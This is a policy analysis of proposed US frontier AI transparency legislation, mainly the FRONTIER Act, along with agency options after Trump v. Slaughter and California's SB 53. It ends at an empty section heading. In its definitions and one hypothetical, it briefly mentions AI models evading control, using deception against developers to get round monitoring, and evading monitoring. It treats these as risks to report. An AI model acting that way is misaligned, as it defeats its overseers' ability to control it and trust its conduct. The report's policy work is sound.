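# Running and enforcing a national transparency standard for frontier AI in the United States

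## What developers would have to disclose and what an agency would have to do

No US federal law in force requires developers of the most capable AI models to disclose how they manage those models' dangers. California, New York and Illinois do have such laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), describes the three states' statutes on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined other organisations in a letter to Senate leaders. The letter called the companies' recent transparency commitments a step forward, but noted that they were voluntary and asked for binding standards.

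A transparency law leaves most safety decisions with the developer. The developer writes its own safety rules, must publish and follow them, and must tell the government when something goes seriously wrong. A government office collects the filings, tries to verify them, and acts against developers whose filings are false or missing. Several bills in Congress would set up such a system, and most of them would add stronger powers.

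### Where the bills stand in December 2026

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026, with two more sponsors from each party. As of early September, LegiScan's legislative tracking page, *US HB9925* (2026), showed only the introduction and a referral the same day to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology. If Congress does not pass the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

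The sponsors developed the bill as part of a broader package, the Great American AI Act, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The June draft of that package would have displaced state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought it offered too little to justify overriding the states. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators working on a separate draft wanted a legal duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, and that their draft would also override state AI laws.

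On 19 November Trahan released a section-by-section summary of an updated FRONTIER Act (the November revision), with full bill text to follow, according to her press release on Targeted News Service. The same day Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of a second bill, the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists the bill's main parts as mandatory safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and a targeted emergency power to stop dangerous models. On 2 December the three published a discussion draft, which is bill text they are circulating for comment before introducing it, according to a release on Targeted News Service.

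*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious frontier bills as of 4 December: these two and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act goes furthest by requiring developers to get approval before releasing a model, while the FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Hashim and colleagues also report that a White House body, the SI Force, has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, so some outside checking may begin before Congress votes on any of the bills.

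### Which developers the July text covers

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, sets exact thresholds and deadlines, though the full text of the November revision may change them. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification by the developer. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training such a model, so the law can apply to it well before it has a product to sell.

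Two higher tiers depend on revenue and spending on AI development. A large frontier developer has had gross revenues above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the preceding 36 months. A very large frontier developer has had revenues above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion over the same period. Affiliates' revenue and spending count towards the totals, and the test applies again on the first day of every month. Developers in each tier have all the duties of the tiers below it.

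A developer has to pass both halves of the test, so a laboratory that spent $3 billion over three years and sold almost nothing would stay in the bottom tier, where it would not need a safety framework or an audit. The sponsors did move some way towards covering such firms by cutting the revenue threshold for a large developer to a tenth of the $500 million in the June draft.

The July text also gives the official in charge, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, the power to raise the thresholds by regulation but not to lower them. The Under Secretary must review them at least every two years and take account of advances in algorithms and hardware. Those advances are mostly reasons to lower the thresholds, because they let a developer reach a given level of capability with less computing power. If a dangerous model one day takes fewer than 10^26 operations to train, only Congress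 could bring its developer under the law.

### What developers would publish, file and report

Almost every duty turns on the term catastrophic risk. In the July text this means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident also has to involve the model in one of these ways:

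- giving help that is not publicly available with the development or release of a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or conduct that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that people can already get in similar form elsewhere, risks from lawful federal government activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage. Slower or more diffuse harms, such as many small frauds that add up to billions of dollars, also fall outside the definition because the threshold applies to each incident separately.

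The frontier AI framework is the developer's standing account of how it deals with these risks. It has to cover the developer's risk thresholds, how it tests models against them, how the results affect decisions to release a model or use it internally, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects model weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) from theft, and how it responds to incidents. It also has to describe the internal governance that makes staff follow these practices. A developer that broke its published framework would be breaking federal law.

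A developer publishes a transparency report each time it releases a new frontier model or substantially modifies an existing one. The report includes routine details about the model, such as its release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. The part that matters for safety is the list of catastrophic risk assessments carried out under the framework, with their results and the extent of any outside involvement.

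There are four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, and it is the only kind that requires someone to have already been harmed. The third is loss of control of a model, a phrase the July text does not define. The fourth is a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to get round controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

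The table sets out the July text's duties by tier.

| Developer | Duty | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every frontier developer | Transparency report | Before or at the release of a new or substantially modified model | The public, on the developer's website |
| Every frontier developer | Report of a critical safety incident | Within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it happened | Under Secretary, in confidence |
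| Every frontier developer | Report of an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Within 24 hours of discovery | A law enforcement agency with jurisdiction |
| Every frontier developer | Unredacted copy of anything it published with redactions | No deadline given | Under Secretary |
| Large and very large | Frontier AI framework | One year after enactment or 90 days after first qualifying, whichever is later; review at least yearly | The public |
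| Large and very large | Justification for a material change to the framework | Within 30 days of the change | The public |
| Large and very large | Compliance audit by an outside auditor | Same starting date as the framework, then yearly; publication within 30 days of receiving the report | The public, Under Secretary, Attorney General and participating state attorneys general, all in redacted form |
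| Large and very large | Summary of catastrophic risks from internal use of its models | Every three months, or on another agreed schedule | Under Secretary, in confidence |
| Large and very large | Registration statement and fee | Same starting date as the framework; renewal yearly, or sooner if a model changes hands or the details materially change | Under Secretary, who publishes a list of registered developers |
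| Very large | Hiring a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) | One year after the first IVO with capacity gets its licence, or 90 days after first qualifying, whichever is later | n/a |
| Very large | Publication of the IVO's assessment report, which the IVO writes at least every six months | Within 30 days of receiving it | The public, in redacted form; the Under Secretary gets the original directly from the IVO |
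| Very large | Response to the IVO's recommendations | 14 days to answer the IVO; 30 days to report to the government | The IVO, then the Under Secretary |

One gap is that a company that ran its strongest model purely in-house would publish nothing about it, because a transparency report is due only when a developer makes a model available to someone else for use. The Under Secretary would learn of the model's risks through the quarterly summary, but only if the company was in one of the upper two tiers. All developers would still have to file incident reports.

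The second gap concerns the bottom tier, the smallest frontier developers. A transparency report must list the risk assessments that the developer carried out under its framework, but these developers need not have a framework. Under a literal reading, one of them could publish a complete report without mentioning catastrophic risk. The Under Secretary might be able to narrow this gap through rules on report format, but a change to the wording by Congress would be cleaner.

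### What happens to state law

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law on the same subject. Congress can set a floor, which lets states demand more, or a ceiling, which does not. The July text sets a ceiling over three subjects: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. States could not adopt or enforce laws on these subjects that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers. They would keep their generally applicable laws, rules for businesses and people who use AI, protections for children and control over what state agencies buy. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July text names the California, New York and Illinois statutes as the preemption clause's targets, so the word "new" does not appear to spare laws already on the books. The clause has no delayed start, but the federal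 framework duty begins a year after enactment at the earliest, so developers could spend that year under neither the state laws nor the federal duty. In a press release reproduced by Capitol Releases, one supporter of the bill asked for state laws to stay in place until their federal replacements were ready.

The November revision would keep stronger state laws. So would the other two bills, according to Hashim and colleagues, who call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. Jacobs likewise describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling". A federal agency administering a minimum standard would have a somewhat different job from the one in the July text, because developers would still file with the states too, and the agency would have to decide how closely to match its forms and deadlines to the states'.

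### What the agency would have to do

The agency's work consists of six tasks: writing the rules, receiving the filings, reviewing incidents, verifying what developers have said, ordering corrections and penalising violations. The July text gives the first three to the Under Secretary and divides the rest among private assessors, the Secretary of Commerce and the Attorney General.

The agency would have to write rules first because several duties have little content without them. Within 180 days of enactment, the Under Secretary must set minimum requirements for frameworks, create a licensing system for IVOs, and define which changes to a model or framework are big enough to trigger a new disclosure. Each rule has to go through the ordinary federal process, in which an agency publishes a proposal and considers public comments before issuing the final version. If the agency met the deadline,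 developers would have about six months to write frameworks that satisfied the new requirements. They would have less time if the agency finished late, because the July text does not extend their deadline to match.

The Under Secretary would have to run a registry, a confidential channel for incident reports that members of the public could also use, and another for the quarterly summaries, and would have to limit access to staff with a specific need to know. Developers would publish their frameworks and transparency reports on their own websites, and would generally send the government a copy only if they had redacted something. Agency staff would therefore have to look for these documents, keep dated copies, and notice when a required document is missing.

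The Under Secretary must review every incident report from a developer and may review those from the public. State attorneys general can also sign up to receive the reports. From 2028, the Under Secretary must also give Congress and the President a yearly summary of the incidents, with the details anonymised and aggregated. The July text contains little about what should happen after a review, such as warning other developers of a flaw they may share.

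Private parties would do most of the verification. The compliance auditor checks whether a large developer substantially followed its own framework. For very large developers, an IVO judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The Under Secretary licenses the IVOs, can order an extra assessment of a very large developer at any time, and can see the unredacted assessment report and the material behind it. The agency has much less power and information for developers below that tier. The July text does not give it administrative subpoena power, which would let it demand documents or testimony without first going to court. It is also unclear whether the agency would see a full compliance audit, because one clause lets it request the redacted version, while another requires developers to send it an unredacted copy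 of anything they redact before publishing.

If a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce can suspend or restrict its development, release or internal use, at first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days. But the July text gives the Under Secretary no express power to order a developer to fix an ordinary defect, such as a framework that skips a required topic. An IVO can recommend changes and give an opinion on the developer's response. The licensing rules have to cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", which may give the Under Secretary some leverage, but a binding order would normally have to come from a court.

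Penalties go through the courts as well. The Attorney General, or a state attorney general who has signed up to receive the reports, can sue for up to $1 million per violation per day and ask for an injunction. The Under Secretary can do neither. The agency would have to spot the violation and pass on enough evidence for an attorney general to prove it, but the July text includes no process for this. It lets IVOs refer violations to the Attorney General but has no matching provision for the Under Secretary.

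## Which agency should run it

The three serious frontier AI bills of December 2026 would all put the regulator in the Commerce Department. Congress has other choices. CAISI already tests frontier models from inside Commerce, and the FTC already pursues companies for false claims. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed a testing programme in the Energy Department, and several senators have wanted a new independent commission.

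### What the job requires

The agency needs the power to make binding rules, because the July text leaves the minimum content of a safety framework to regulation. It needs the power to investigate, or it will know only what developers choose to file. Its staff need enough technical skill to recognise an inadequate risk assessment. It has to keep unredacted filings secret, since they may describe security weaknesses or show how far a model can help someone build a weapon. It needs some independence from both the White House and the industry. It also has to start quickly, because the July text allows only 180 days from enactment for the first three sets of rules.

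These criteria do not deserve equal weight. Congress can grant rulemaking and investigative powers to almost any agency in a few lines of statute, so an agency's current lack of them is a weak objection. Expertise, staff with security clearances and a working office take much longer to create. The Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* has made independence from the White House the hardest criterion to meet.

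Political pressure could make the agency spare a developer the administration likes, or pursue one it dislikes. The second danger is plausible. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) recounts that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk to national security" after the company declined to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology. In a dispute like that, an administration would have strong leverage over the developer if the office holding its unredacted safety filings sat in a department whose head could suspend its models.

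### CAISI

Commerce created CAISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and placed it inside NIST, a research agency that writes technical standards and has no general regulatory role. CAISI measures what models can do in areas such as hacking and biological weapons, compares American models with foreign ones, and publishes voluntary guidance. Its access to unreleased models depends on agreements with their developers, the first of which Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024. The agreements have led to some fixes. OpenAI said in September 2025 that CAISI had found two new security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent product, and that it had fixed them within one business day. But no developer has to sign an agreement, and CAISI cannot demand documents, issue rules or fine anyone.

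The House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), H.R. 9363, sponsored by Obernolte, would write that arrangement into law. It would rename CAISI the Center for AI Security and Innovation and keep it inside NIST for five years. The centre would run classified and unclassified evaluations under voluntary agreements, study models from foreign adversaries, and check whether companies were adopting voluntary standards. The bill expressly denies the director any regulatory, rulemaking or enforcement authority, but it allows the Secretary of Commerce to study whether the centre should become a separate agency and what further powers it should have.

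The committee put off a dispute over how much money to authorise and approved the bill unanimously on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that, by mid-September, none of the AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer, including this one, had reached the House floor.

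The usual argument against giving CAISI enforcement powers is that it would lose the companies' cooperation. A developer takes a risk when it volunteers an unreleased model and notes on what went wrong in training, and it would do so less often if CAISI could fine it for what the notes contain. Aviation offers some support for this argument. NASA, rather than the Federal Aviation Administration, has collected pilots' confidential safety reports since 1976, because pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences.

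H.R. 9363 applies the same logic broadly. The centre would need a company's consent to publish anything the company gave it, and no federal, state, local or tribal government could use that information to regulate the company's related activities. Suppose a developer gives CAISI logs showing that a model evaded its monitoring, then publishes a transparency report that omits the episode. If Congress had passed both bills, the Under Secretary apparently could not use those logs to act on the omission. It is less clear whether the ban would also cover CAISI's own test results, which the company did not supply.

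The cooperation argument is a weak case against having a regulator at all, because a disclosure law makes the basic filings compulsory and the agency does not depend on goodwill to get them. Banks must let examiners in, and the examiners see a great deal of confidential and embarrassing material even though their agencies can penalise the banks. Voluntary access is also least reliable where the government needs it most, since a company with something serious to hide can stop sharing.

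But the reply does not cover everything CAISI does. Much of CAISI's value comes from exploratory testing that no statute could specify in advance, and developers would probably share less of that work with an enforcer. This is a reason to keep CAISI separate from the regulator and let it advise, but it does little to justify stopping the regulator from using what CAISI learns when a developer's public statements turn out to be false.

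CAISI's place in a scientific agency also gives it little protection from politics. In April 2026 the administration dropped its plan to have a former Anthropic researcher run the centre and chose Chris Fall, who has since left. A Commerce spokesman cited Fall's scientific leadership. The Daily Signal pointed out that Anthropic was at odds with the administration at the time. Such an office is hard to insulate from industry or politics, because many of the people best qualified to lead it come from the companies it would oversee, and the administration may judge candidates by which company they worked for.

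### The June 2026 executive order

While Congress debated CAISI's future, the White House gave some of the most sensitive testing to a wider group of agencies. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in early June 2026, called for a classified process to measure models' cyber capabilities and decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Six bodies, including the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and NIST, had 60 days to set it up, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*. The government then asks participating developers for access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

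The order could not replace a transparency law. It covers only cyber capabilities, participation is voluntary, and a later President can revoke it. Revocation has already stopped one proposed federal reporting scheme. In September 2024 Commerce proposed a rule requiring developers to report regularly on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, relying partly on an executive order from President Biden. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and Commerce never finished the rule.

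The order shows what happens when a security agency runs the process. The NSA can keep secrets as well as any body in government, but neither the test for a covered model nor the criteria for a trusted partner is public. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standards and decides whether a model meets them, so nobody outside the agency can catch an error. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres have secure facilities and do not depend on developers' money, though adding them would take more time and resources. A new civilian regulator could also draw on their expertise while it was still hiring.

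Responsibility is also becoming scattered. The Treasury co-leads the cyber benchmark and the voluntary sharing arrangement, but Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government* found little public information about which Treasury offices would do the work or how much capacity they had. Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, asked the White House for a comprehensive approach to AI safety and cyber threats, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. Their letter went to Michael Kratsios, who directs White House science policy, and Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who chairs a White House task force on superintelligence. A statute that named one lead office would partly address their request.

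### A new office in Commerce

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act have changed their minds twice about what that office should be. Their June draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, built on CAISI. It would have established the centre in statute, requiring the Secretary of Commerce to set it up within 60 days and appoint a director within three months after that. The director would have kept a long list of voluntary work, such as writing security guidelines, testing American and foreign models and helping other agencies run evaluations, but would also have held most of the regulatory duties, including the oversight of outside verifiers. The *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, places the centre in the Commerce Department and does not mention NIST as its parent.

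So the June draft went against the argument that a testing centre should stay out of regulation. H.R. 9363, which Obernolte also sponsors and which followed within three weeks, is in line with that argument. So is the July text, which leaves out CAISI and gives the regulatory work to an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Together, H.R. 9363 and the July text divide the work sensibly, with CAISI testing and the Under Secretary regulating, but they do not connect the two. The July text does not require the Under Secretary to consult CAISI, and H.R. 9363 would block much of what CAISI could share.

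The July text creates the Under Secretary in a single line of its definitions, which provides only that the Secretary appoints this person. The sponsors' *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) calls the officer's rulemaking authority "narrow". The bill does not establish an office for the Under Secretary, provide special hiring authority, authorise a general budget or set a date for the appointment. But the deadline for the rules runs from enactment, so if the Secretary took four months to find someone, the new Under Secretary would have about two months to take all three sets of rules from proposal to final version.

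The President appoints the other under secretaries at Commerce, and the Senate confirms them. This one would answer only to the Secretary and, on the most serious decisions, would only advise. The Secretary has to consult the Under Secretary before suspending a model in an emergency, but can go ahead without their agreement. The July text also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk. That would stop the White House from improvising a ban through another department, but it would also concentrate the power in a Cabinet member whom the President can dismiss at any time.

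The bill puts some limits on the Secretary. A final suspension order needs a written finding that sets out the facts. The developer can ask for a hearing on the provisional order that comes first, and can challenge the final order in court. Congress must receive a copy of each order within three days. These limits mainly guard against misuse of the power against a developer, and do little if an administration would rather not enforce the law. The July text relies on state attorneys general to act in that case. They can sue on their own, though the federal Attorney General can put a state's case on hold by suing over the same violations.

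The November revision would fix the most obvious defect by creating an Office of AI Security under a Senate-confirmed assistant secretary. An assistant secretary ranks below an under secretary, but Congress would have a specific office to fund and question. Confirmation hearings would let senators ask about a nominee's ties to AI companies and get commitments on how the nominee would use the powers. But Senate confirmation can easily take longer than 180 days, so the final text should let someone fill the post temporarily or start the rulemaking deadline when the first assistant secretary takes office.

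The sponsors' approach has broad support, though most public comment is about the bill as a whole. In a press release reproduced by Capitol Releases, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the July text "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he noted that it still had flaws. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, also backed the bill after the sponsors worked to address its criticisms of the June draft, according to another release on Capitol Releases. ARI was less favorable, titling its statement *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

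A more basic objection is that Commerce exists to help American business. Since 2025 it has run a programme to promote exports of American AI, so the same Secretary would be responsible for both promoting the industry's products and policing their dangers. The department does have experience regulating companies, since its Bureau of Industry and Security enforces export controls and can issue subpoenas and impose fines. But that bureau has often had to weigh security against sales, and an AI office would have to do the same.

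### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC can already act against some false safety claims. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and if it matters to their decisions. The FTC does not have to prove that the company knew the claim was false, whereas the July text's ban on false statements in transparency reports applies only to statements a developer makes knowingly. For two decades the commission has treated it as deceptive for a company to publish a privacy policy and then ignore it, and it could treat a developer's safety framework the same way.

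The FTC has already brought a case involving AI and physical safety. In 2024 it alleged that Evolv Technologies, which sells AI weapon scanners to schools, had exaggerated what its scanners could detect. The settlement barred Evolv from making such claims and let some schools cancel their contracts, but did not include a fine.

A frontier safety framework is a harder case for the FTC than those it normally handles, because it is a technical document that mostly experts and officials read, and most consumers never do. The FTC would have to show that a false statement about, say, tests for biological weapons was likely to affect someone's decision to use the product. That would be easier if the company had advertised its safety record, and business customers might well care about such statements.

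Silence is a bigger obstacle, because a developer that publishes nothing about catastrophic risk has usually made no claim that could mislead anyone. Telling half the truth does count as deception, for instance if a company publishes the tests that a model passed and leaves out the ones it failed. The FTC made this distinction in 1984, in a case about International Harvester tractors that could spray hot fuel at their drivers. It held that the company had not deceived farmers by saying nothing about the danger, but that its failure to warn them was unfair.

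The FTC's authority over unfair practices might cover some failures to disclose AI dangers. The agency has to show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. That test suits a tractor that has already burned people better than a model that might one day help someone make a weapon. Using this authority to require every developer to publish a framework would be a stretch, so Congress has to create that duty.

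The FTC's penalties for a first offence are also weak. In general it can seek a fine only if a company has broken an earlier order or an FTC rule, or has done something that it knew the commission had already found unlawful. For example, the FTC's first privacy settlement with Facebook, which became final in 2012, carried no fine. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019, after the FTC accused it of breaking that settlement. A developer that ignored its own framework might likewise face little more than an order to stop the first time.

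Congress could create the disclosure duties and treat each breach as a breach of an FTC rule, as it did for children's online privacy in 1998, so that fines would be available from the start. It could also let the FTC write AI rules through the ordinary notice-and-comment process, which is faster than the one the agency must use for most of its consumer protection rules. The FTC has strong investigative powers, which it is using in its 2026 investigation of AI developers, and decades of experience taking companies to court. But it has few staff who could judge a test for loss of control over an AI system. It is used to guarding trade secrets but has little experience with classified weapons research.

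Until this summer the FTC had one more advantage, its independence from the President.

### Trump v. Slaughter

The FTC Act let the President remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump removed Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter for none of these reasons. The reason given in her termination letter was that her continued service was inconsistent with the administration's priorities, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 Supreme Court decision that upheld this limit on removing FTC commissioners.

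On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three for the President and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the President, so anyone who exercises that power must answer to the President, who can remove them at will. The FTC issues binding rules, decides cases and sues companies on behalf of the United States, and the Court considered all of these executive acts. An agency running a frontier AI law would do at least some of the same things.

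In a separate case that day, *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld job protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve. The vote was five to four, according to Troutman Energy Report's *Supreme Court Ends For-Cause Removal Protections for Members of Independent Federal Agencies* (2026). The majority relied on the Fed's distinct history and the founders' view that politics should not interfere with monetary policy. Justice Sotomayor, who dissented in *Slaughter*, asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should get this exemption. A new AI regulator could hardly claim a history comparable to the Fed's.

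Slaughter had told NPR the previous autumn that it was vital for the Court to preserve the commission's independence, as Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports. Losing that independence matters for a transparency law because a President could now replace commissioners who pursued a favoured developer or refused to pursue a disfavoured one. The FTC is no longer much better insulated from the President than Commerce is, though its decisions are still somewhat more visible than a single official's because several members must vote.

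Congress probably could not get around the ruling by protecting the July text's Secretary-appointed Under Secretary from dismissal. An official whom a department head appoints and supervises is an "inferior officer", and the Court has twice allowed Congress to limit the removal of some such officers. The Congressional Research Service notes that *Slaughter* may have called those decisions into question without overruling them. Even before *Slaughter*, the exception covered only inferior officers with limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority, and the Under Secretary would write regulations and license verifiers.

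Congress still decides how much power to hand over. Justice Gorsuch pointed out that Congress might need enough votes to override a veto if it wanted to take power back from existing agencies. An AI law does not yet exist, so its drafters can account for presidential control from the start. They can require Senate confirmation, make the agency publish reasons for its decisions and keep its discretion narrow. Requiring the agency to explain publicly why it closed a serious case would be especially useful, because an administration would then find it harder to protect a developer quietly.

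### A new independent commission

Hawley and Blumenthal's 2023 framework for licensing advanced AI proposed an independent body, and Senator Michael Bennet has proposed a commission to oversee digital platforms. A commission with members from both parties and staggered terms should change course less abruptly than a single official, and it would have no other mission, such as promoting exports, to distract it. It could also recruit members with different kinds of expertise.

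After *Slaughter*, the President could probably dismiss those members at will. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could recover part of the lost balance by requiring a quorum, which is a minimum number of members in office before the commission can act, or a supermajority vote, which might force the President's party to win over a member of the other party.

Both devices work by preventing action. They would help a developer that had fallen out with the White House, since a bare partisan majority could not vote to punish it. But they would also make it easier for a President to prevent enforcement by leaving seats empty until the commission lost its quorum. The Federal Election Commission lost its quorum in 2025 and could not open new enforcement cases. A commission without a quorum would still receive developers' filings, but it could not issue rules or approve a lawsuit.

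It would also be the slowest choice. The President would have to nominate several members and the Senate would have to confirm them before the commission could hire senior staff or propose its first rule. Independence might have justified that delay before June 2026, but the delay is harder to justify now.

### The Energy Department

By 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal had turned to an existing department. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced that September, would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up an evaluation programme for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over the information the department needed, and could not release a model unless they complied. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day. Hawley argued that the testing would better inform Congress and the public about the risks of the most powerful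 systems. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The case for the Department of Energy rests on its national laboratories. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore have large supercomputers, secure buildings and scientists who know how nuclear weapons work. The department's nuclear security agency has already worked with Anthropic to test whether its Claude models could reveal dangerous nuclear information. No other candidate is nearly as well equipped to handle secrets, and only CAISI has comparable technical skill. The department also has some experience as a regulator, since it sets efficiency standards for household appliances and can penalise manufacturers that break them.

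The Energy Department's weakness is that it is also a partner of the AI industry. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which directs the department to build an AI platform for science with help from private companies. The department's own history shows the risk of combining such roles. From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and critics came to think it put promotion ahead of safety. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave its safety work to what is now the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Its promotional work went to a body that later became part of the Energy Department.

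The Hawley-Blumenthal programme is also designed for a different job, which is to have government scientists test models before release. A transparency law depends on collecting, publishing and checking what developers say about themselves. Energy could learn to do that, but its laboratories would help mainly with the checking. A Commerce regulator with no stake in the Genesis Mission could get much of the benefit by paying the laboratories to test specific claims, while handling the filings and decisions itself.

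### How the candidates compare

A Commerce office along the lines of the November revision looks like the best of these choices, mostly because *Slaughter* has removed the main reason to accept a commission's delays or the FTC's lack of technical depth. The office would work better if CAISI stayed separate but could pass evidence to it. The FTC should keep its existing power over deceptive claims, which would give the government a second way to act against a developer that had misled its customers. This would not protect against White House interference, since the President now controls both agencies.

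| Candidate | Binding rules | Power to investigate | Technical skill | Distance from politics and industry | Keeping secrets | Speed of set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | None, and H.R. 9363 would keep it that way | None; relies on voluntary agreements | High for its size | Low; Commerce picks its head and it needs companies' goodwill | Good | Already running, but would need new powers |
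| New Commerce office | Yes | Limited in the July text, which has no subpoena power | Would have to hire or borrow it | Low; somewhat better with Senate confirmation | Would have to build secure systems | Moderate; slower if confirmation comes first |
| FTC | Yes, but slowly unless Congress changes the procedure | Strong | Limited on frontier models | Low since *Slaughter*, though several members vote | Good for trade secrets, weak for classified material | Fast for deception cases, moderate for new duties |
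| Energy Department | Would need a new law | Strong under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Very high in its laboratories | Low; it is a partner of AI companies | Best of the group | Moderate |
| New commission | If Congress grants it | If Congress grants it | Would start from nothing | Low to moderate; several members, whom the President could probably remove | Would have to build secure systems | Slowest |

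## How California, New York and Illinois divide the work

Under the FRONTIER Act's July text, one office would receive developers' reports and the Attorney General's office would take violators to court. California has divided the work this way since 1 January 2026, when its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect. New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later, and Illinois enacted its law only in mid-2026, so nearly all the practical evidence comes from California's eleven months under SB 53.

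### Who does what in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives the work to three bodies that already existed.

| Body | What it receives | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | Critical safety incident reports from developers and the public; large developers' summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models | Reviews developers' incident reports; sends the Legislature and the Governor a yearly anonymised summary |
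| Attorney General | Reports from developers' employees about serious dangers or violations | Sues for civil penalties; publishes a yearly anonymised summary of the employee reports |
| Department of Technology | Public comments on who and what the law should cover | Recommends changes to the Legislature every year |

None of the three can write general rules about what developers must file. Cal OES can issue regulations only to recognise equivalent federal standards.

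Legislators had considered giving the Attorney General more of this work. In July 2025, SB 53 still sent incident reports to the Attorney General, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). The bill had also let the Attorney General make rules, but the final version instead has the Department of Technology make recommendations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

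The recommendations are a limited substitute because the California Department of Technology's review covers only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department took public comments until 1 June 2026, and its first report is due by 1 January 2027. It does not have to consider whether the list of reportable incidents is too narrow, and only the Legislature can change that list. AEI favours mandated transparency as a starting point because the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. By the same reasoning, fixing the list of incidents in a statute is risky.

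### One incident, step by step

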